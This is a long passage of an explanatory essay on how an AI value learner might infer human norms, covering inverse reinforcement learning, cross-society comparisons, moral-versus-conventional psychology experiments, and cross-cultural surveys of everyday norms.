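Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *disentangled* if it makes the same behaviour optimal as the true reward does under all the dynamics considered. Their method learns separate functions for the immediate reward and for the value of what follows. It can also make the reward depend only on the state, so that actions affect the reward only through the states they lead to.

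The tests changed the environment after training. In a maze, an agent learned to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall, and then had to go around the right. In another test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run and then lost the use of two legs. With a learned reward that depended only on the state, the maze agent reached the goal consistently, and the ant turned around and crawled forward on its hind legs. The ant scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for one that kept the behaviour it had copied from the demonstrations. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, the maze agent tried to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

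A state-only reward would have to attribute the tidy family's behaviour to the floor alone, giving the floor a value of 3.5/0.9, or about 3.9. On the paved street, it would predict that they take their shoes off half the time. That is closer to the true 27% than the 97% that the simple reward for taking off shoes would predict, but it leaves out the bother of taking shoes off.

This restriction doesn't separate hygiene from custom, because standing indoors in shoes is also a state. If shoes always dirty the floor in the homes a learner observes, a reward for clean floors and a reward for bare feet fit its observations equally well. With a greeting or a prayer, people may care only about the action itself, and a learner that considers only results would have to attribute a false purpose to it.

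### When cultures do not share a reward

These results assume that everyone the learner observes has the same reward function, but different cultures may have different ones. Suppose the learner sees the tidy family only on the filthy street, and its observations of a paved street come from a town where people value taking off their shoes at 2, as a sign of respect, and do so 88% of the time. It would conclude from the two together that *c* = 2 and that *g* is (3.5 − 2)/0.9, or about 1.7. It would infer that the tidy family enjoy taking off their shoes and care little about the floor, when they dislike the bother and care a great deal about the floor.

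The learner could not detect its mistake from the data, because two equations with two unknowns almost always have a solution. A third town might expose it. If shoes there dirty the floor half the time and people have the tidy family's values, they will take their shoes off 78% of the time, while the learner predicts 94%. This would be Cao and colleagues' other case, in which no single reward fits everyone. But the mismatch would not show whether the towns differ in values, beliefs, patience or some local condition the learner had not accounted for.

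The cultures that differ enough to be informative may also be the least likely to share a reward function. For example, parents who live on filthy streets might teach their children to value a clean floor, so conditions and values change together. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) makes the same point about companies in different markets. If the companies' payoffs also change from market to market, each market has to be analyzed separately, and pooling the data does not help identify them.

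One way around this is to follow the same people as their conditions change. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single person in an environment that varies over time. A value learner could do this with migrants, or with families before and after the council paves their street. It would have to allow for habit, though. If a family kept taking off their shoes for years after the paving only out of habit, the learner would mistake them for the respectful family.

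Another approach assumes that people share less. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward has a separate component for each value, and each agent has its own weights for those components. The method needs a starting list of the relevant values. Its tests used simulated firefighters and simulated drivers on a road network based on Shanghai's. The drivers' weights were hard to learn because a route that served one value tended to serve others as well.

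### When people comply because of the neighbours

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an individual's reasons for following a rule, which may differ from the group's reasons for having it. The difference hardly matters for a pure coordination rule. For example, a reward for keeping left explains the behavior of British drivers but not French ones, while a reward for avoiding collisions explains both, as long as the learner treats other drivers as part of the environment. The learner could therefore discover that which side people drive on is a convention.

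Rules that people follow to avoid punishment are harder to classify as arbitrary or welfare-relevant. If a village enforces both clearing the irrigation ditch and wearing a hat while doing it, an AI system would correctly conclude that villagers dislike punishment, but it would not learn which rule brings the water.

To find out how much villagers care about the rules themselves, the learner would have to observe villagers in places where neighbours punish more, less or not at all. Liu and Lin studied a similar problem, in which a company's profits depend on its rivals' decisions. They prove that seeing more kinds of dynamics can't replace seeing more kinds of rival behaviour. With two states, two actions each for the company and its rival, and no restrictions on the payoffs, a researcher needs to observe two sets of dynamics and three patterns of rival behaviour.

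The patterns also need to be clearly different. Rivals who enter a market 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time technically satisfy the condition, but as Liu and Lin put it, "identified is not the same as measured". If the differences are ten times smaller, a researcher needs about 100 times as much data, or about 10,000 times as much if the payoff depends on two rivals acting together. For norms, the larger figure would apply to a punishment that hurts only when two neighbours join in.

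Liu and Lin illustrate the difficulty with two US airlines. Southwest was active in 95% of the cases in which they examined American Airlines' decisions, so they had little evidence of how American Airlines behaves without it. Even the effect of Southwest that they could estimate best had a range of uncertainty about six times as wide as the range of American Airlines' observed behaviour. A learner would face the same problem with a norm that nearly everyone enforces.

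### Counting societies with and without a hazard

A learner can avoid the question of individual motives by asking which societies have a rule. In an invented example, the learner knows of twelve societies, six of which live with some hazard.

| | Has the rule | Lacks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | 5 | 1 |
| **Hazard absent** | 1 | 5 |

Suppose that if the rule is a response to the hazard, a society has it with probability 0.8 where the hazard is present and 0.2 where it is absent. If the rule is a convention, the probability is 0.5 everywhere. Ten of the twelve societies fit the hazard explanation, and each of them is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under that explanation as under the convention explanation. The two that don't fit are each 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. The likelihood ratio for all twelve is

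1.6<sup>10</sup> × 0.4<sup>2</sup> ≈ 17.6.

A learner that began by considering the two explanations equally likely should now be about 95% confident that the rule is a response to the hazard. If it began with 10% confidence, it should now be at about 66%.

The calculation assumes that the twelve societies are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose instead that the six with the hazard all descend from one ancestral society and the other six from another, and that they mostly kept the rules they inherited. The learner then has something closer to two independent cases, one of each kind. If both fit, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6<sup>2</sup> = 2.56, which raises a prior probability of 50% to 72% and one of 10% to 22%. Researchers who compare real societies have to correct for this lack of independence.

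The calculation also assumes that the learner had this hazard in mind from the start. If the rule is a convention, an unrelated condition has about a 2% chance of matching it in ten or more of twelve independent societies. A learner that searched 40 unrelated conditions would have a better than even chance of finding at least one that matched that well.

### When the count misleads

If all twelve societies have the rule, the likelihood ratio for the hazard explanation falls to 1.6<sup>6</sup> × 0.4<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.07, which is strong evidence against this particular hazard. The rule might still protect people from something that every society faces. If societies adopt such rules with probability 0.9, twelve independent cases favour this explanation over a convention by 1.8<sup>12</sup>, or more than 1,100 to 1. But if all twelve inherited the rule from one ancestor, they count as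 a single case and the ratio is only 1.8. A universal rule may therefore be vital or just an old habit that nobody had a reason to change.

Useful rules can also be rare. If only one of the six societies with the hazard has the rule, and none of the others do, the ratio is about 0.27, and a learner that began at 50% would drop to 22%. Yet the rule might work very well, and the other five societies may never have discovered it or may have a different solution, such as filtering their water instead of boiling it. They may also be stuck without it, as groups can be in Henrich and Boyd's model. The probability of 0.8 in the example assumes that most societies find and keep the rules they need. Where they don't, the learner may discard a rule that its new users lack and would benefit from.

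A false belief about a hazard can produce the same pattern as a real defence against it. Suppose people in six swampy regions often catch fever and blame it on a red flower that grows there. If five of these regions and one of six dry regions ban the flower from homes, the likelihood ratio is again 17.6. The learner would be right that fever caused the rule, but wrong to infer that the rule prevents fever.

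Studying individuals more closely doesn't solve this problem. As Rawat and Rust explain, inferring preferences from behaviour means assuming that people choose what is best for them given their beliefs about the consequences of their actions. If the learner has information that the red flower is harmless and assumes that the villagers have it too, it will infer that they simply dislike red flowers. If it treats their caution as evidence about the flower, it will infer that the flower is dangerous.

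People can also be wrong about a hazard and still have a useful rule. Villagers who shut their windows at dusk because they think night air causes fever are mistaken about the air, but they keep out mosquitoes. The ban on flowers and the rule about windows could have the same distribution across societies. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether households that follow each rule have less fever than those that don't.

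## Experiments on how people separate moral rules from conventions

A learner that can study only one society can still ask its members how they regard a rule. For example, it could ask a family whether it would be all right to wear shoes indoors if the host allowed it, or in a country where everyone does. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked children and adults questions like these to find out whether people separate moral rules from conventions.

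### Turiel's questions

The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg believed that young children see all rules alike, as things that adults impose and enforce. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel doubted it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he took from philosophers the idea that moral rules apply everywhere and that no authority can suspend them, and he built a test around it. A researcher describes a misdeed, asks whether it is wrong, and then asks whether it would still be wrong in other circumstances. Turiel's theory predicts these answers for two familiar examples:

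| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at another school, or at another time? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts someone | It's against the rules |

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, researchers tried the test with moral violations, such as hitting and stealing, and breaches of convention, such as chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name. The results overwhelmingly matched the prediction, and most children could separate the two kinds by age four. Later studies found the same pattern among people of several nationalities and religions, and among autistic children.

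Asking whether an authority could permit an act doesn't always separate moral rules from conventions. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, asked 30 American four-year-olds about acts that each child had already called bad. The children said the act would still not be okay with the teacher's permission in 70% of answers about moral violations, such as hitting, and 64% of answers about conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school. That difference could be due to chance. With only 30 children, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but on the classic account most of the children should have accepted pyjamas with the teacher's permission. They did rate the moral violations as more serious.

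The same children rated taking more chalk than another child as no worse than wearing pyjamas. Another 32 children heard that both children had helped equally to carry the chalk outside, but this made no difference to the ratings. Yucel and colleagues suggest that young children find it harder to see the harm in unfair sharing than in hitting. If so, a value learner that relied on their ratings would tend to miss rules whose benefits are hard to see.

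### Whose behaviour children correct

Children's reactions when someone breaks a rule also show how they regard the rule. In *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012), 64 three-year-olds met a puppet called Max. Each child, Max and an adult wore matching bracelets and called themselves Daxos. A second puppet, Henri, wore a different bracelet, had a French accent and called himself a Fendi.

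The adult then showed each child how to do four things, and one of the puppets did them differently. In one game, the adult pushed a block across a board with a suction cup, while the puppet tilted the board to make the block slide. Other children saw the puppet destroy something the adult had made, for example by tearing up her drawing. The table gives the number of children who protested at least once.

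| | Puppet from the child's group | Puppet from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Played the game differently** | 13 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| **Destroyed the adult's work** | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The children corrected both puppets equally for trying to work a music box in a way that couldn't succeed, so they weren't simply shy of Henri. His accent wasn't the reason either. In a follow-up with 32 more children, the outsider spoke like everyone else and the adult no longer introduced the games with "We do it like this!", but 12 of 16 children still corrected the insider and only 6 of 16 corrected the outsider.

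Scolding is weak evidence about whether a rule is arbitrary, but which rule-breakers people scold may be more informative. If villagers correct each other's greetings but let visitors greet as they like, a learner can infer that the villagers regard the greeting as their own custom. The learner can only make this inference if it sees outsiders break the rule. Schmidt and colleagues didn't test whether children would defend an outsider's drawing, because the adult whose work the puppets destroyed always belonged to the child's group.

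Three-year-olds also treat opting out of a rule differently from breaking it. In an experiment cited in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (Yucel, Hepach and Vaish, 2020), they protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule but not a conventional one. In the 2020 study, 66 children and 64 students watched a woman reach over and tear up a picture by hand. Half had learned that the picture belonged to the woman beside her, and half that the game was to tear pictures with a ruler. Both groups saw the same final scene, but their pupils reacted differently, and they looked more at the other woman when the picture was hers. An AI system learning values from that scene alone could not have determined which rule the woman had broken.

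A rule can also fall between Turiel's two patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Orthodox Jewish children said that no authority could lift various religious rules, but that the rules did not apply to everyone. A household robot that learned from their families should follow the rules in their homes, even if someone in authority says it needn't, and stop following them when it moves to a household of another faith. It couldn't do this if it combined the two answers into a single score for how moral a rule is.

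### The widow who eats fish

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder, with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, asked similar questions in India. *Culture and moral development* (2012), a reprint of their 1987 study, describes interviews with children aged five to thirteen and adults from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar. The study compared these families with Christian and Jewish families from Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago.

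The Indians and the Americans both thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Indians also considered it a serious moral offence for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, or for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. The study found almost no rules that people in Bhubaneswar treated as mere conventions. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that morality there covers much more than harm, justice and rights.

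Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups had different beliefs about what the acts would do. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish is a "hot" food that would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, and that she might then have sex, offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. They also believed that a son who ate chicken so soon would keep his father's soul from salvation. On this reading, the Indians and the Americans both objected to harming a family member but disagreed about whether eating fish or chicken could do so.

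Beliefs alone could produce such a difference. In an invented example, people in two towns disagree about whether an act hurts anyone, but those who share a belief about this judge the act the same way, whichever town they live in.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that the act hurts someone | 90% | 10% |
| Condemn it, among those who believe this | 95% | 95% |
| Condemn it, among those who don't | 20% | 20% |
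| **Condemn it, overall** | **87.5%** | **27.5%** |

The 60-percentage-point gap comes entirely from beliefs about harm. If 70% of the people in Town A who saw no harm in the act condemned it anyway, those beliefs could not explain the whole gap. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask each person whether the act is wrong and whether it hurts anyone.

### Offensive acts in three cities

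Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked both questions in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre in the south and poorer Recife in the northeast. In each city, they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children from each of two social classes. The stories described private acts that might offend people without hurting anyone. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it, a family eats its dog after a car kills it, and a son breaks a promise to visit his dead mother's grave. In the other two stories, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret, and a man has sex with a supermarket chicken, then cooks and eats it.

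The interviewers asked each participant whether the act hurt anyone and whether seeing it would bother the participant. They also asked whether someone should stop or punish the actor, and whether it was all right for one country to have such a custom and another not to. The table gives the average percentage of adults who wanted to stop or punish the actor. The last two columns count only answers from people who said that the act hurt nobody and would bother them.

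| City | Poorer adults | University students | Poorer adults, no harm seen | University students, no harm seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 63% | 35% | 65% | 47% |
| Porto Alegre | 57% | 34% | 60% | 41% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 19% | 78% | 16% |

Social class mattered much more than place. Students in Philadelphia answered more like students in Recife than like the poorer adults interviewed outside a McDonald's near their campus. Four in five of those adults would have stopped or punished the family that ate its dog, compared with one in ten of the students. The class difference remained when the researchers counted only acts that people considered harmless, so beliefs about harm don't explain it. City had no significant effect on answers about punishment. It affected answers about foreign customs only when the researchers limited the analysis to acts that people found offensive but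 harmless, and then the Philadelphians were more tolerant than the Brazilians.

Class may be a proxy for something else, such as education. Race can't be the whole explanation, because everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was white. Whatever the explanation, a value learner that learned "American values" from students would have misjudged people who lived a few streets away.

Turiel's colleagues object to the question about punishment because people also punish breaches of convention, and the interviews support this. About 60% of the adults wanted to stop or punish a boy who came to school without his uniform, compared with an average of 45% for the offensive acts. Yet they generally accepted that uniforms could differ between countries. The main result still holds, because the answers about foreign customs differed just as clearly by class. But Haidt and colleagues never asked whether an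 authority could make the acts acceptable.

The psychologist Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues filled that gap in studies published in 2016 and 2020, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They asked about using a flag to clean a toilet, eating a pet dog and defecating in a Buddhist temple, with questions close to Turiel's own. People gave the moral pattern of answers even for many of the acts they called harmless. Turiel and two colleagues had found something similar in 1991 among American high school and college students, many of whom said that incest was wrong everywhere and regardless of the law, but didn't mention harm, justice or rights. Turiel's team kept their definition of morality intact by not calling these judgements moral, but this didn't explain why the students answered as they did.

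### When offence counts as harm

The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked participants about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking it. Most people would call table manners a convention, but participants tended to say that spitting would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it. Nichols argued that strong feelings, in this case disgust, make people treat a rule as more than a convention. But people who condemn an apparently harmless act may still see a victim in it.

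Edward Royzman and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 and also asked whether Bill's behaviour negatively affected anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71% of participants said that it affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to say that the hosts' permission made no difference. In another experiment, the researchers measured how easily participants felt disgust, then waited two weeks before asking them about the disgusting acts. This time, only participants' ratings of harm, and not their disgust, predicted whether they thought an act would be wrong without a rule against it, or in a country that accepted it.

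These results seem to conflict with those from Brazil and Philadelphia, where the groups that condemned the acts were influenced more by how much an act bothered them than by whether they saw harm in it. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Haidt and colleagues asked whether anyone was "hurt", and their stories were about private acts. Bill spits in front of other guests, who could easily be "negatively affected" without being hurt.

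A value learner needs to know which kind of negative effect people mean, because offence alone doesn't make a norm welfare-relevant. Bill drinks from his own glass. If the other guests feel only disgust, the rule against spitting could still be a convention, but if they might catch something from him, the rule could protect their health. A system that recorded only that 71% of people saw a negative effect would treat the two cases alike.

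### Serious harms that people excuse

Early experiments used harms that young children know, such as hair-pulling. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested whether adults would judge worse acts the same way. They recruited 1,635 people online, 16% of them outside the United States. Each person judged two versions of one scenario, such as a teacher spanking a disruptive pupil with or without the principal's permission. The table gives the percentage who said that each act was OK.

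| Act | When allowed | When forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing soldiers in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission made every act more acceptable, but in four of the six cases most people still disapproved of the act. Distance in time and place also mattered. Participants were much more willing to accept whipping on a ship 300 years ago than in 2004, and 11% said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, compared with 7% for the American South. The order in which people saw the two versions affected their answers in most scenarios, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

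The philosopher Ben Fraser argued that these people might be applying one moral principle throughout, that harm is acceptable when it is necessary for something important. Three centuries ago, whipping may have been the only way to keep a ship's lookout sober. People may also assume that military authorities know what training is necessary. Permission would then change their factual beliefs but not their values.

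Quintelier and Fessler (2015), in *Confounds in moral/conventional studies*, answer with a scenario from an earlier study that kept the period, the place and the law the same. An American crew sails in international waters in 2010, under the flag of a country that allows both whipping and withholding food as punishment. In one version, everyone on the ship considers whipping appropriate, and in the other, everyone accepts withholding food instead. Participants were more likely to accept the whipping where it was the custom, and the reasons they gave showed no sign of Fraser's explanation.

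Quintelier and Fessler also criticise the standard questions. If shouting for a waiter is normal somewhere, nobody there has reason to object to it. But people who imagine a school where everyone hits each other probably still imagine that the victims mind and the teachers forbid it. Hitting might therefore seem wrong everywhere partly because people never picture a place that fully accepts it. However, pupils who all agreed to be hit, as boxers do, would also be wronged less, so a question that removed every objection to hitting might remove part of the harm as well.

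Researchers who agree on the data still disagree about how universal these judgements are. In *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues defend their experiment in seven societies, five of them small-scale. Participants rated seven harmful acts, including rape and unprovoked wife-beating, on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated each act again as if an important person had approved of it, or as if it had happened long ago or far away. The researchers expected participants to condemn the acts less in these cases, because they theorised that moral judgement evolved to help people manage their standing among those around them.

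*When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (Piazza and Sousa, 2016) reanalysed the answers. Between 77% and 98% of those that began as "bad" or "extremely bad" stayed in that range, depending on the society and the question. Piazza and Sousa argue that people treat a harm as wrong everywhere when they see it as an injustice, which would explain why many excused the hard training of soldiers but few excused rape or wife-beating.

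Fessler and colleagues reply that they never expected people to approve of these acts, only to condemn them less. When an authority approved of the act, people softened their judgements more than four times as often as they hardened them. When the act was far away, they did so more than eleven times as often. Piazza and Sousa report a smaller imbalance. Among answers that still rated the act as bad, 16% softened and 10% hardened. The scale may explain some of the imbalance, since a person who started at "extremely bad" could not harden their judgement. The two findings, that most people still condemn the acts and that judgements soften more often than they harden, can both be true. Because of the first, a value learner should not infer that people in a community find beating wives acceptable just because a local leader approves of it.

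### How people regard a rule and what the rule does

Turiel's questions measure how people regard a rule, which can differ from what the rule does. The cooks who add ash to maize out of tradition would describe the rule as a convention, even though it prevents disease. The villagers who ban red flowers because they think the flowers cause fever would treat a harmless plant as a moral matter. British drivers would correctly identify driving on the left as a convention, agreeing that Parliament could switch the country to the right, but they would give safety as their reason for keeping left.

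The answers are therefore more useful to a value learner when kept separate than when combined into a verdict of "moral" or "conventional". People's answers about other places help the learner predict whether they would object if it followed a different rule abroad. The reasons they give suggest a purpose for the rule, which researchers can check. Asking both whether an act is wrong and whether it hurts anyone helps separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.

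These disagreements call for different responses. If two communities differ only over whether red flowers cause fever, evidence could in principle settle the matter, and a system that keeps the ban's purpose would protect people from mosquitoes instead. Some adults in Philadelphia agreed that eating a dead pet hurt nobody but disagreed about whether to punish the family. More data on the effects of dog meat wouldn't bring them closer, so the system's designers or users would have to decide whose judgement it should follow.

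The widow's case combines both problems. Researchers could test whether fish increases sexual desire, but not whether her husband's spirit would suffer. People who came to doubt that fish has this effect might still condemn her for eating it, out of respect for the dead or because widows in their town never have. A learner could ask them whether she would still be doing wrong if fish had no effect on her, though some may refuse to imagine it.

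## Surveys of norms across societies

A value learner needs comparable records from many places to find out which rules vary between places for a reason. Psychologists have been collecting such records since 2000 by asking people in dozens of countries how appropriate it is to laugh at a funeral, sing in a library or flirt on a bus.

### Tight and loose countries

*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) reports a survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations, conducted between 2000 and 2003. In the paper, a culture is *tight* if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and *loose* if its norms are weak and people tolerate deviance. Participants rated their agreement with six statements about their country, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." People in some countries tend to agree with almost any statement,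 so the researchers subtracted each person's average answer across the whole survey. They then averaged the results by country and multiplied them by ten. Pakistan had the highest score, at 12.3, and Ukraine the lowest, at 1.6. Norway scored 9.5, Japan 8.6 and the United States 5.1.

The country averages were very reliable, but nationality explained only 13% of the variation between individuals. Evidence from outside the survey supports the scores. Tight countries had more accurate public clocks, and fewer of their people wrote with the left hand. The hand a person writes with hardly affects anyone else, so people in tight countries may put more pressure on each other even where nobody's welfare is at stake.

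Participants also rated 12 behaviours in 15 situations. In tight countries, they considered fewer behaviours appropriate in a typical situation, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.55. The designers of a robot that moves to a tight country should therefore expect people to object to more of what it does, but they can't tell from a tightness score which rules people will enforce or what the rules are for. The finding that tight countries have faced more threats, such as disease and territorial conflict, doesn't show that any particular norm protects people from them.

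### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

Twenty years later, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) repeated much of this survey and added a question about why people might object. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* describes their results from 25,422 people in 90 societies. They asked about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, or 150 combinations. Twelve of the behaviours came from the earlier survey, and the new ones were resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. Each participant rated a random selection of combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers recoded as −2.5 to 2.5. The results below come from the 71 societies in their main analysis, and the full sample gave similar results.

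People in different societies gave very similar ratings. The researchers' account, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, reports that ratings of different behaviours within one society varied much more than ratings of one behaviour across societies. For example, Eriksson says in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* that people all over the world find listening to music on headphones inappropriate at a funeral and appropriate on the street.

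Some participants also chose the main reason someone would disapprove of an act. They could say that it was *inconsiderate* (bad for other people), that it was *vulgar* (coarse or indecent), or that it *lacked sense* (did the person no good). They could also answer that the problem was something else or that nobody would disapprove. An act's score for each concern is the share of people who chose that concern.

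Eriksson and colleagues used nine dilemmas to compare what they call *individualistic morality* across societies. People with a more individualistic morality put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. In one dilemma, respondents say which is right if they must either cause someone pain or be disloyal to their kin. Average scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

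The researchers then split the societies into two halves by how individualistic they are. The two halves agreed closely on which acts raise which concern. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in each concern that the behaviour alone doesn't explain.

| Concern | Example | Correlation between the two halves | Dependence on the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inconsiderate** | Laughing out loud in a library | 0.92 | 60% |
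| **Vulgar** | Kissing in a job interview | 0.96 | 9% |
| **Lacks sense** | Reading a newspaper at the movies | 0.88 | 79% |

People judge whether an act is vulgar almost entirely by the act itself, but their judgment of whether it is inconsiderate depends largely on where someone does it. A learner can use this difference within a single society. It can't change people's surroundings to test why they follow a norm, but it can compare how they react to laughter in libraries and in parks. If they object only where others are trying to read, the rule probably has something to do with the readers, whereas people who object to cursing wherever they hear it probably dislike the cursing itself.

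More individualistic societies were more permissive overall. The average rating rose by 0.28 for each point of individualistic morality, which implies a difference of about 0.9 between Ethiopia and Sweden on a scale five points long. People in individualistic societies were especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour but relatively strict about acts that were inconsiderate or lacked sense. These patterns held up when the researchers took account of national wealth, and also when they allowed for similarities between societies that are close neighbours or speak related languages.

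Another possible explanation for the strictness about acts that lack sense is that people in individualistic societies judge an act more harshly just because it is unusual. The strictness almost disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how common people thought each act was. If this explanation is right, "it makes no sense" would often be a reaction to something unfamiliar, and a learner that took it as the purpose of a rule would be mistaken.

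### Predicting a norm from shared concerns

If societies share the concerns and differ mainly in how much weight they give them, a learner could predict how people will judge an act that it has never seen anyone do in their country. A simple formula for a society's rating of an act is

rating = *b* − *w*<sub>I</sub>*I* − *w*<sub>V</sub>*V* − *w*<sub>S</sub>*S*

where *I*, *V* and *S* are the shares of people worldwide who call the act inconsiderate, vulgar or lacking in sense. The number *b* is the society's rating of an act that raises none of these concerns, and each *w* is the weight that the society gives to one concern. Eriksson and colleagues estimated weights for each society in much the same way, by fitting its ratings of the 150 combinations to the three concerns.

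Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people worldwide call laughing in a library inconsiderate, 10% call it vulgar and 15% say it lacks sense. An individualistic society has *b* = 2.2 and weights of 5, 3 and 4 for the three concerns. Its predicted rating is

2.2 − 5 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.15 = −1.7.

A less individualistic society has *b* = 1.6 and weights of 3, 4 and 3, which gives −1.05. The table adds two more acts.

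| Act | Inconsiderate | Vulgar | Lacks sense | Individualistic society | Less individualistic society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing in a library | 60% | 10% | 15% | −1.7 | −1.05 |
| Laughing in a park | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Cursing on the pavement | 20% | 60% | 5% | −0.8 | −1.55 |

The individualistic society is more relaxed about cursing and about laughing in a park, but stricter about laughing in a library. A learner that knew only that the society was permissive would misjudge its norm about laughing in a library. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports a similar reversal in the real data, where societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser norms about laughing in the park.

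To estimate *b* and the three weights, the learner needs to know how people in the new society judge at least four other acts that raise the concerns in different proportions. It could ask people for the weights instead, but that works well for only one of the three concerns. Across the 71 societies, people's ratings of how much inconsiderateness mattered to them correlated at 0.84 with the weight the researchers estimated from their judgements. The correlation was only 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lack of sense.

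The method also can't predict a rule that exists in only one place. If researchers asked people worldwide about putting bright feathers on an arrow, most would presumably say that nobody would disapprove. The formula would then predict that the Awá don't mind either.

Even a correct prediction doesn't show whether the norm is a convention. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* concludes that everyday rules are not arbitrary, because they reflect universal concerns about cooperation, respect and community. But breaking an arbitrary convention can be inconsiderate once people rely on it. For example, a library might arbitrarily choose its top floor rather than its ground floor for silent reading, but laughing there would still disturb people. The survey also recorded only what participants thought was wrong with the acts, not whether the acts made anyone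 worse off.

### Twenty years of change

Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings of 12 behaviours in 22 societies with those from the survey of 2000 to 2003. People mostly still objected to the same things in the same places. The changes were small, but many went in the same direction in nearly every society. The average rating rose by 0.56 for crying, with an increase in every society, and by 0.48 for listening to headphones, with an increase in all but one. The average rating of flirting fell by 0.34, with an increase in only four societies, and that of arguing fell by 0.31, with an increase in only three.

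A value learner that relied on twenty-year-old data would therefore have been right about most of these norms, but it would have underestimated how much people disapprove of flirting and overestimated how much they disapprove of crying. Two surveys can't show whether the norms changed gradually or all at once. The 22 societies also changed together, so they aren't 22 independent pieces of evidence. For example, people in all of them may have got used to headphones over the same period.

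Norms became slightly more permissive overall and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, as the researchers had predicted. Contrary to their prediction, norms also became stricter about vulgar behaviour. The researchers suggest that people have become more considerate and now object to vulgarity because it might offend someone else. If they are right, some of the concern for others that surveys detect is only concern about offending them. Cursing doesn't fit the trend well, since its average rating rose by 0.09.

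### Why the agreement may be overstated

The choice of questions favours agreement. The researchers wanted behaviours and situations that people everywhere would recognise, such as eating, talking and arguing, and asked their local collaborators to report any that were not relevant in their society. A survey of this kind leaves out rules about what a widow may eat or who must take off their shoes. The survey also lost answers where disagreement was likely. To satisfy ethics committees, collaborators in Saudi Arabia omitted the questions about kissing, and those in Kuwait omitted the questions about kissing and flirting.

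The participants were also more alike than the populations they came from. Their average age was 27, and at least 55% were students. Social class mattered more than place in Haidt and colleagues' interviews, so a survey of students could make countries look more similar than they are. However, Eriksson and colleagues found almost no difference in individualistic morality between students and other participants. Their national averages also correlated with those from representative surveys, at 0.81 for religious belief and 0.72 for acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The samples therefore seem good enough to rank societies, but they may still understate how much societies differ.

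The scale for individualistic morality also has a weakness. Its nine dilemmas had the same general structure everywhere, but some of them worked differently in different societies. For example, people in one country might find it unusually hard to choose disloyalty to kin for reasons that have little to do with the rest of their morality. Two societies with the same score may therefore have slightly different priorities.

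### How people respond to offenders

Many of the same researchers had already studied how people think others should respond to someone who breaks a norm. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) surveyed 22,863 people, about four in five of them students. One scenario showed someone using up a shared resource. Four others described behavior that was merely out of place, such as singing in a library or sleeping in a restaurant. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the person, avoid them in future or do nothing. Other scenarios measured attitudes to physical confrontation.

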